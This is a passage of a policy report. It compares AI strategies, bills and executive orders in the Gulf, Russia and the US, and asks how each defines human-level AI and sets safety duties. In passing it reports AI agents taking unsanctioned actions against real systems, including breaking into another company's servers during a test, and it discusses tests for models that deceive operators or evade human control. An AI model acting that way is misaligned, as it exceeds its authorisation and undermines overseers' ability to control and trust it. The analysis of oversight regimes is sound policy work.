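Saudi Arabia's National Strategy for Data and AI, which the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) launched in 2020, aims for the country to rank among the top 15 in AI, train more than 20,000 specialists and attract about 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) in investment by 2030. As with China's 2017 targets, none of these requires a generally intelligent system. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East puts Saudi spending on digital government services in 2025 at $8.53 billion.

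SDAIA's principles on AI ethics and guidelines on generative AI are advisory. According to Noqta, Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific statute and relies on its data protection law. SDAIA oversees both that law and the strategy, so it has to promote AI and also restrain its use, as China's planning agency does.

Qatar's 2019 strategy has six pillars, including ethics. In 2024 its prime minister announced 9 billion riyals (about $2.5 billion) in incentives for technology, innovation and AI.

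Gulf governments also need advanced chips, and American export controls let the US government attach conditions to them. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, provided they met security and reporting requirements. These conditions are stricter than anything in the strategies, because a company that breaks them can lose its supply. But they are mainly about who controls the hardware and whether it could reach a rival country, so a company could keep its chips secure and still train a dangerous model on them.

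The table compares the investment and adoption goals in each document with its safety provisions.

| Document | Money, computing or adoption | Safety provision | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE strategy to 2031 (2017) | AI across government services; infrastructure for a test bed | Strong governance and effective regulation, as a goal | Statement of policy |
| Saudi strategy (2020) | 75 billion riyals of investment and 20,000 specialists by 2030 | None among the main numerical targets | Statement of policy |
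| DIFC Regulation 10 (2023) | None | Register, human-set limits, certification for high-risk use | Law in one free zone, with fines |
| UAE International Stance (2024) | Computing clusters and data centres, without sums | Checkpoints in AI tools | Foreign-policy position |
| UAE charter | Global leadership in adopting AI | Safety standards and human oversight | Principles with no named enforcer |
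| US chip authorisation (2025) | Up to 35,000 processors each for G42 and Humain | Security and reporting requirements | Condition of supply |
| UAE Central Bank note (2026) | None | Model inventory, periodic tests, human oversight | Advice from a regulator that can withdraw licences |
| UAE agentic AI plan (2026) | Half of federal government within two years | None among the criteria for judging ministers | Instruction to ministries |

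### Whether adoption should come first

Schwab and colleagues discuss a serious argument for these priorities by Anton Leicht, who writes about countries that host no frontier developer. Companies determine a model's abilities when they train it abroad, where a Gulf government can neither license nor tax them. Even the EU, with its much larger market, has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act. Leicht also doubts that international agreements can bind an American government that regards AI as a strategic imperative. Countries without a frontier developer will feel AI's disruption but receive few of its gains, so Leicht thinks they should concentrate on how people deploy it.

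Strict demands on foreign developers might produce little but paperwork, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and, at little extra cost, supply thorough safety documents only in the markets that insist on them. Gulf officials also worry about the pace of legislation. Zawya reports that the UAE's attorney general, Hamad Saif Al Shamsi, has said that "we must not wait for legislation to govern technologies". The Central Bank's guidance is a good example of this approach, because it reached every licensed institution without a new statute.

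This is a reason to regulate deployment, though, and the UAE has done little to regulate it in its own ministries. Schwab and colleagues reply to Leicht that most countries in their sample already regulate deployment through rules for purchasers, platforms and supervised firms. The UAE's federal government has an advantage over most regulators because it is the customer. It could refuse to buy any agent that lacks evidence of testing, wherever the developer is based. Japan's government already does something similar through check sheets in its purchasing process, and it repeats the checks after a major model update.

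Incident reporting is the more urgent gap. The UAE does not require serious AI incidents to be reported, although its active financial supervisor could receive such reports from banks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in ten test runs of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Ministries that run agents across half their work should expect some failures, and without a reporting duty one ministry may not learn from another's mistakes.

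The argument also assumes that Gulf countries will continue to have no frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues put the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 training operations, as California's law does. By a rough calculation, 35,000 GB300 processors could perform that many operations in less than two months. Money, data and skilled researchers matter too, so the chips alone will not make G42 or Humain a leading laboratory. But the UAE says it wants to build advanced models, and if it succeeds, it will be able to regulate a frontier developer at the point of training. None of the Emirati documents in the table imposes a duty that begins when a model reaches a certain capability or amount of computing.

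The UAE has institutions that could enforce a safety duty. In June 2026 it established the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which Schwab and colleagues count as one of only four AI-specific bodies with enforcement powers in their sample. Banks already answer to a supervisor that does not share their adoption targets. The new authority could supervise ministries in the same way, provided that the government does not judge it, too, on how quickly they adopt AI.

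## Official texts that compare AI with human ability: Russia and the US Congress

Russia's national AI strategy, like the Emirati white paper, describes a machine with the general abilities of a person, but the Russian text has the authority of a presidential decree. Few official texts include such a description. The other main examples come from Washington, where an advisory commission, a defence act and two bills have all addressed AGI or superintelligence since 2024. Only the bills would restrict companies, and neither has passed.

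### Russia's "strong" intelligence

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's AI strategy in October 2019 through *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (President of the Russian Federation, 2019). The strategy's term for AGI is универсальный (сильный) искусственный интеллект, "universal (strong) artificial intelligence", meaning a system that can, like a human, solve various tasks, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. The strategy describes building such a system as a hard scientific problem and says that success could have both positive and negative consequences.

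Under the 2019 wording, technology qualifies as ordinary AI if it imitates human cognitive functions and its results on specific tasks are at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. A chess program can therefore qualify by matching people at one task, while strong AI has to resemble them across many. Like the Chinese state newspaper's four qualities, the phrase "like a human" doesn't specify which humans or how close the resemblance has to be.

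Apart from research, Putin's orders in the decree are all for the government. The government had to draw up a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence", report to the president every year on the strategy's progress, and set aside money in each budget from 2020 to 2030. Developers don't have to do anything when their systems come close to strong AI, and there is no procedure to follow up the remark about negative consequences. The single sentence on AGI in the UK's 2021 strategy also comes with no duties for developers and no procedure.

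In November 2023 Putin announced a new edition of Russia's AI strategy, with broader research into generative AI and large language models, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. The 40-page amending decree followed in early 2024. Werner's *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (2024) lists among the changes a deadline of 1 July 2024 for officials to make AI development part of a wider government programme.

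A comparison with human ability entered Russian legislation in July 2026, when Putin signed a law on "large fundamental models". According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), such a model carries out a large number of intellectual tasks at the level of a human, provides information, decisions or forecasts for goals that a human operator sets, and has at least 1 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The parameter minimum excludes very little, since the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion in 2019 and often wrote incoherent stories. The definition therefore depends mostly on the human-level requirement, and Interfax reports no test for it.

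Russian developers have little reason to dispute that phrase, because meeting it brings benefits. The law offers them support, including access to training data, and lets the government reserve sensitive uses, such as state information systems, for "sovereign" and "national" models. Both kinds must process their data in Russia with the participation of Russian companies. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, says AI models must fully conform to Russian law and traditional values.

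Some of these conditions are strict, but they concern where a model comes from and what kind of content it produces. A developer could apparently meet them with a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities. A safety law would reverse the incentive, and a company facing inspection would argue that its model falls well short of human ability.

### The Commission's "Manhattan Project"

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations between the two countries, put AGI at the top of its 32 recommendations in November 2024. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with a role for the Pentagon in giving the project priority.

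The commission defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The second threshold is higher than the first and is close to the "Superhuman" level on Google DeepMind's ladder. A machine that equalled an average adult at everything would meet only the first. Whether Congress would be funding AGI or something nearer to superintelligence depends on which threshold it followed.

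Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He also compared the programme with the space race. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are awkward models, though, because their success was obvious once a bomb exploded and astronauts walked on the Moon. An official running an AGI contract would have to decide whether the company had delivered AGI, so the contract would need a much better definition than the commission's.

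The recommendation contains no safety condition, though one would have been easy to add, since a government that pays for a model can require tests before it accepts delivery. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, also criticises the proposal, calling it a militarised race based on "threadbare evidence". China's own documents, which emphasise adoption, support at least some of that criticism. Unless the Jamestown Foundation is right that AGI has long been a critical objective for Beijing, the United States would be racing a competitor whose government cares more about putting AI into factories than about building AGI.

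### A Pentagon committee without a definition

Congress did legislate on AGI a year later, in the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, but only to create a committee. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, note that the defence act is one of the few bills Congress must pass every year, so legislators use it for measures that might not pass otherwise. The 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025 with nearly two dozen provisions on AI.

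Section 1535 requires the secretary of defence to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The committee must:

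- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI that is more advanced than any existing system, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI;
- forecast which models, algorithms and chips could lead to AGI;
- assess what adversaries are doing, including any pursuit of AGI, and prepare defences against their use of it;
- study how advanced AI would affect military commanders, including whether people could still override it;
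- propose ethical and technical guardrails that keep human decision-making "to the extent practical".

The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, which an earlier version did define. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Rounds defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and distinguished them from narrow systems built for specific tasks. This definition is close to the term's ordinary meaning.

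Congress dropped the definition and took AGI out of the committee's name. It also removed a passage on funding AGI through purchase commitments and loans, and added the quarterly meetings and the work on human override. The enacted version therefore puts more emphasis on control than the original, but is vaguer about its subject.

The missing definition does little harm to a study committee, because no company's duties depend on it and the members can examine a worrying system without first deciding whether it is general enough. The phrase "more advanced than any existing" systems is a bigger problem, because a model that was beyond the state of the art when the act passed could be an ordinary product by the time the committee discusses it. Basumallik and colleagues note that the act separately requires a standard assessment framework for models the Pentagon already uses, so a system should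 at least move from one process to the other as it enters service.

If the Pentagon has kept to the timetable, the committee has met at least twice. The section doesn't require it to publish minutes or interim findings. The first document the public has a right to see is the unclassified part of its report, which the deputy secretary must send to Congress by 31 January 2027. The committee's legal basis expires at the end of 2027.

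### A bill to test and a bill to ban

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would place duties on companies. Its preamble describes AI as advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains" (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). But as Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains, the bill covers systems based on the computing power used to train them, not on a comparison with humans. The threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as California's.

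Developers above that line would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the trained model itself). Anyone who failed to comply could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The department would run classified tests with expert attackers and look for behaviour such as deceiving operators.

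However, a developer would have to take part in the tests but not pass them. It would then receive a formal report and recommended containment measures, which the bill does not oblige it to adopt. A company that had cooperated fully could release its model the next day, even if the model had done very badly. Hawley and Blumenthal leave stronger rules for later, giving the energy secretary 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing.

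Under the bill, the programme's officials would help Congress determine whether AI could reach superintelligence, and would prepare options, up to nationalisation, in case it "seems likely to arise".

The bill went to the Senate commerce committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter lists no action since. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on AI legislation of their own. The two have sponsored several AI bills together, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the testing bill is advancing.

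Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit superintelligence. They announced the plan on 3 September 2026 and introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Their definition seems to have changed in between. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" people's cognitive abilities in "a broad range" of areas, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), also uses "exceeds".

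If those reports are exact, the change determines whether the ban covers AGI as well as superintelligence. "Match or exceed" would ban a machine that equals people, while "exceed" would ban only a better one. Neither version requires the system to be far beyond the best experts, as most researchers' definitions of superintelligence do.

Both versions also ban any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general ability. The September summary gives overthrowing the US government as an example.

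The ban alone would affect few products at first, so the broader measure is a pause on developing "advanced" AI, which Stan reports as systems trained on 10^25 operations or more. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before release. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", or forced closure.

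Some employees of the leading AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should gamble on it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about these risks, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus there even on milder rules, and President Trump opposes regulation. At the United Nations that week, Trump announced that AI would be renamed "super intelligence".

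### Who would decide that a machine equals a person

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the ban, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right and the "match or exceed" wording had been law, the release would have been illegal, and the new agency would have had to supervise Astra's destruction. Brockman had a commercial reason to make the claim, but under the ban OpenAI would have had an even stronger reason to deny it, so someone else would have to judge whether a model qualified.

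| Text | Comparison with people | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Russian strategy (2019) | Solves tasks, thinks and adapts like a human | No named judge |
| Commission's recommendation (2024) | At least equal in all domains, and better than the sharpest minds at every task | No named judge; in practice, whoever signs the contracts |
| Defence act, section 1535 (2025) | None, since AGI has no definition | The committee, for its own studies |
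| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | None in the scoping test | Training records settle the matter |
| Russian law on large models (2026) | Human level on many intellectual tasks | No judge in Interfax's account |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | Better than humans in most domains or tasks | The planned Department of AI, with a board of expert advisers |

A department with good scientists would still need a test. "Most domains" requires a list of domains, and the result would depend on how finely the department divided them. Suppose it adopted Hendrycks and colleagues' ten, and a model beat people in only five. That is arguably "a broad range", as in the September summary, but it isn't "most". If mathematics were one of the five, splitting it into algebra and geometry could make the same model illegal, provided it beat people in both. The department would also have to decide which people to compare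 the model with, since "human cognitive performance" could refer to the median adult or the median specialist.

The clause about easy modification makes the test harder still. Besides examining the model as the company delivered it, evaluators would have to try adding tools, memory or further training, and then decide whether the improvement was easy. The answer could depend on who makes the change, since an engineer at the company might do in an afternoon what an outsider couldn't do at all.

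No one can directly test whether a system could disempower humanity, either. Casar instead lists a system's "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, or modifying its own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these traits, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters because some of the traits are common. Any chatbot that can write a convincing phishing email can deceive humans in some sense, so a literal ban would cover many existing products.

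American courts may refuse to enforce a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, and defendants facing a 20-year sentence would quickly challenge the law on that ground. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system exceeded people in most domains, so any uncertainty in the measurements would help the defendant.

Requiring approval before release puts the burden of proof on the developer. A drug manufacturer, for instance, has to show the American regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective. If the new department worked like that, a developer would have to show that its system was not superintelligent, and an inconclusive test would keep the product off the market. This is the best defence of the bill's loose wording. Legislators often give a regulator a broad standard and expect it to supply the details in rules. But the ban would be permanent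 from the start, before the department had written those rules.

A capability test requires an existing model, so it can show that a company has built superintelligence but can't stop the company from starting to build it. By the time of the test, the company may already be using the model internally. Officials can try to forecast abilities, as the Pentagon's committee must, or test a model repeatedly during training. Sanders and Casar would have their agency monitor systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which might catch a dangerous ability while it was still weak, if abilities emerge gradually enough for tests to detect them.

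Both bills therefore rely on training compute for the duties that have to begin early. A company that starts a training run above Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold already counts as a developer, so it could owe the Energy Department information before the model is finished. Sanders and Casar set the threshold for their pause ten times lower. The pause would stop a lot of work that has no prospect of producing superintelligence. It would also miss a developer that reached the same abilities with less compute. Hawley and Blumenthal anticipate this problem by asking for a plan that accounts for efficiency improvements.

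## US executive orders: a renamed technology and a classified threshold

In 2024, companies in the United States had to tell the federal government when they trained a very large AI model, one whose training used more than 10^26 operations. Hawley and Blumenthal later chose the same threshold for their bill. Companies also had to report their protections against theft and the results of "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to get a model to do harm. These duties came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

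President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. His administration has since asked companies to volunteer their models for testing, and in September 2026 he changed the name of the technology without changing its legal definition.

### Three earlier texts

An executive order normally binds officials rather than companies. Biden imposed a duty on companies by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Because he did this by executive order, Trump was able to remove the duty without a vote in Congress.

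Biden's order defined "dual-use foundation models" as models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many settings. They also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. One example was evading human control through deception, which is much of what people fear from superintelligence. Because a company can't know before training whether its model will deceive anyone, the order set a compute threshold to apply until the Commerce Department could write better criteria. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

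A company whose model did badly in red-teaming had to report the results to the government but could still release the model. No later order guarantees that the government would learn of such a problem.

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 instead defined a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. Anyone can look up benchmark scores, so outsiders could apply this definition roughly, although "near" leaves room for argument. The memorandum directed the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The definition mattered little, however, because the institute could have picked two obvious models without it.

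Trump's first order on AI, in January 2025, called for a national action plan. According to the notes in Counsel Stack's edition of the US Code, the order used Congress's definition of AI from section 9401(3) of title 15, which covers almost any software that makes predictions. The order on Super Intelligence uses the same definition.

The plan came out in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classes it as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. The plan recommends that federal testers work with developers to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also recommends research into how models work internally and how to control them. Much of the rest concerns faster data centre construction, wider adoption and exports.

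The plan has no definitions section and uses "frontier" without specifying which models the word covers. This does little harm in a list of recommendations, because nobody's obligations depend on the word. But the officials who do the testing would need to decide which models to ask for, and the plan gives them no criterion.

### The order of June 2026, step by step

Trump planned to sign a new order on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying that he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Some in the industry had wanted to cut the draft's 90 days of government access to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR that compares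 the draft with the signed order. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, reduced the period to 30 days.

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the outcome as the end of "a brief flirtation" with licensing the most powerful models. In this account, the administration felt it had to do something about AI and hacking but was reluctant to regulate a booming industry.

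The third section of the White House text covers frontier models. Suppose a company is training a model that turns out to be very good at finding flaws in software.

First, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They must also maintain it, so the tests can change as models improve.

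The director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model should become a "covered frontier model", after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and others. The order doesn't give a number or describe what a model at that threshold can do. It allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The company can then ask whether its model qualifies, even while the model is still under development. If it does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government together choose these organisations, which receive the model before the general public. The government must protect the company's trade secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.

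The last clause prevents anyone from treating the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on new models.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered the government access for a single afternoon would comply with the order. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. News reports that describe a month of access "before release" leave out this intermediate stage, which is central to how the scheme should work. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, so the hope is that banks and power companies can use it to find and repair their own flaws before criminals have a similar tool. In another section, Trump tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including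 covered models where appropriate.

Coverage gives a developer privileged customers and the government's help in choosing them, and it imposes no restriction in return. Developers therefore have a reason to want the label, as they do under Russia's law on large models. Even if the NSA found that a model could shut down a regional power grid, the order would not give the agency power to delay the model's release.

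The licensing clause is also narrower than it looks. It bars officials from using this section of the order to create a licence, but it doesn't prevent them from using another law to do so, or Congress from passing a licensing law.

The order's coercive provision is aimed at people who use AI to commit crimes. It tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud, all of which were already crimes, when the offender used AI, including AI agents. The main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so prosecutors would probably not target a company whose agents broke into someone's servers during a test, as OpenAI's did the following month.

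Compared with the earlier federal texts, the order moves the decision about what counts as a frontier model out of public view:

| Text | What brings a model into scope | Who can tell | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023, revoked) | More than 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for biological models | The developer, before training | Reports on training, security and test results |
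| Biden's security memorandum (2024) | Performance near the best on public benchmarks | Anyone, roughly | Nothing, though it may agree to tests |
| Action Plan (2025) | No stated criterion | Whoever chooses the models to test | Nothing |
| Trump's order (June 2026) | A level on classified tests of hacking ability | The NSA, and developers that it informs | Nothing, though it may offer up to 30 days of access |

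Testing a model's abilities has an advantage over counting operations, because it measures the abilities that worry people. A small, cheap model that was very good at hacking would have fallen below Biden's threshold but could meet the NSA's. However, the June order has no equivalent of the limits on virology and autonomous AI research that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends alongside one on cyberattack. A model that could guide an amateur through producing a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, and neither would an AGI with the same weakness, if one were possible.

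### A framework that the public can't read

The benchmark and the framework were due by 1 August 2026. Three days later, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026, *Fortune*) reports that the meeting produced a new voluntary framework for frontier models, which the government has not published. The threshold is not public either, so outsiders can't tell which models, if any, have crossed it.

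There are decent reasons to keep the tests secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, which would make the scores meaningless, and publishing good hacking tasks would give hackers instructions. A foreign intelligence service might also learn from a published threshold what the NSA considers dangerous.

These reasons don't extend to the framework. A company needs to know how to apply, what it must hand over, who will handle its model and how the government picks trusted partners, and none of that would help anybody attack a power station. According to Nolan, smaller AI labs are unhappy about the secrecy. That is understandable, because a lab that wasn't at the meeting may have to negotiate without knowing terms that the officials know and its larger competitors helped to discuss. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the scheme works. If the agencies had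 published even the number of models they tested, Congress could compare it with the number that companies released.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), a companion to the June order, came out three days later. Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the memorandum, which directs the military and intelligence agencies to work with industry so that their staff can use "the most advanced frontier models". The briefing reports no definition of a frontier model in the memorandum. The agencies are also to ensure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

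This last instruction may be the strongest safety provision in any of Trump's texts on AI, because the agencies are customers. A company that wants to sell to the Pentagon can't ignore its requirements as it could an invitation from the Treasury. The provision would be stronger if the memorandum specified how to establish that a model is controllable, but as the briefing summarises it, it does not. Nobody has a reliable test for that, and the same agencies have been told to get the best models quickly.

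### Super Intelligence

Trump justified the new name at the United Nations by arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and that the resulting order cites no other consultation. Trump signed the order on 29 September.

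Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Agencies don't have to revise what they have already issued (Edwards, *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord*, 2026), so older regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. Statutes also keep it, since a president can't rewrite them.

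Agencies complied quickly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the government's voluntary AI standards, announced within days that it was updating its communications. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the State Department sent its staff a cable in October extending the change to emails, speeches and official titles but leaving legal language as it was.

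For now, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever section 9401(3) already defines as artificial intelligence. That definition, from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment to meet objectives set by people.

A spam filter meets this definition. Its designer gives it an objective (keep junk out of the inbox), it predicts whether a message is junk, and it changes a virtual environment by moving the message. A program that recommends films also qualifies. The definition includes no minimum level of ability and no comparison with people, which was sensible when it was meant to set out what a national research programme could study.

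The definition of what the US government calls Super Intelligence fits a spam filter slightly better than it fits a system that researchers would call superintelligent. If such a system developed goals of its own, the case Qing Yuan warned about in *Qiushi*, it would no longer be pursuing "human-defined objectives" in any ordinary sense. Its status under the definition is therefore open to argument, though a court would probably hold that the objectives its developer set at the start were enough.

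The order creates no safety duty, and the practical problems it causes are mostly confusion. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a commentary for privacy professionals, points out that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some legal settings and different ones in others. A software supplier might be subject to a contract that mentions AI, a state law that regulates AI and a new federal guideline on SI, and would have to work out each time whether they cover the same product. The law firm alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (Wiley, 2026) raises the same problem for international standards and companies' compliance programmes.

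The renaming also leaves federal officials without a distinct term for machines far more capable than people, which makes it harder to warn about them. An agency paper on "the risks of Super Intelligence" could now be about biased hiring software, for example.

The order started a process that could have more effect. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. He had to consider whether it should expand or replace the existing definition, list the other laws that would need amending and recommend further action. The proposal goes to Trump, who can pass it to Congress or set it aside, but only Congress can put the definition into the statute.

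Kratsios had roughly three options. He could keep the present wording and change only the name. He could replace the wording with something closer to the ordinary meaning of superintelligence. Wiley's list of laws that might need adjusting includes the CHIPS and Science Act and the legal basis for AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. If those programmes covered only machines that surpass people, a scientist who trains a small model to recognise diseased crops might no longer qualify for funding. Perhaps the most useful option would be to leave "artificial intelligence" unchanged and define Super Intelligence as a separate, much smaller category. Congress could then attach duties to that category, but it would need a way to measure whether a machine belongs in it, and would run into the same difficulties over domains and comparison groups as the bill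 from Sanders and Casar.

Kratsios's views make the third option unlikely to lead to strict rules. In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, he argued against new international governance structures that might hold back innovation, but he also described American work on testing models. Wiley expects any proposal to build on those points.

### What six companies signed

On the day of the renaming order, Trump signed an accord with the heads of leading technology companies. Edwards gives the accord's subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Stanciuc lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

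Its starting point is that developers must answer for the safety of whatever frontier models they build. The companies agreed to four layers of controls:

- monitoring of each model's abilities and alignment during training and after release, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
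- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same safeguards;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

On paper, the accord covers more than the June order. It includes biological and chemical threats, and its monitoring begins during training, whereas a scheme based on release to trusted partners might come too late. One stated purpose is to keep models from hacking or getting into technical systems in unintended ways. This was already a real problem, since OpenAI's agents had done it to Hugging Face two months earlier.

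The outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and Edwards describes no requirement to tell the government or the public what the auditor found. A company could receive a damning audit, decide it had dealt with the criticism and say nothing. Edwards also reports no definition of a frontier model, deadline for appointing the auditor or standard for the audit. An auditor who checked only that the monitoring software was switched on might satisfy the wording.

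Edwards does not mention a penalty either. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Compared with the repaired clause in the first section, the accord has an addressee and a fairly specific list of actions, but no Inspectorate.

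The accord may still have some indirect force. American regulators can pursue companies that deceive their customers, so a signatory that advertised independent audits without commissioning any would be taking a risk. Shareholders can sue directors who ignore clear warnings, and an audit report addressed to a board committee is a clear, dated warning. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the accounting firm EY, encourages boards to take a more active role in oversight. EY sells audits, so it has an interest in promoting them, but large companies tend to listen to their accountants. These pressures act mainly on companies with something to lose in court, and they act after the fact.

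The accord also binds only its six signatories, to the extent that it binds anyone. They include most of the leading American developers, but no Chinese companies and none of the smaller American labs that were complaining in August.

A few days later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump Forms ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate Federal Efforts* (Edwards, 2026) describes its job as coordinating federal efforts to sustain American leadership in the technology. The description doesn't mention safety, but a body with that job could well influence how hard the agencies press companies for access to their models.

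### How voluntary is voluntary?

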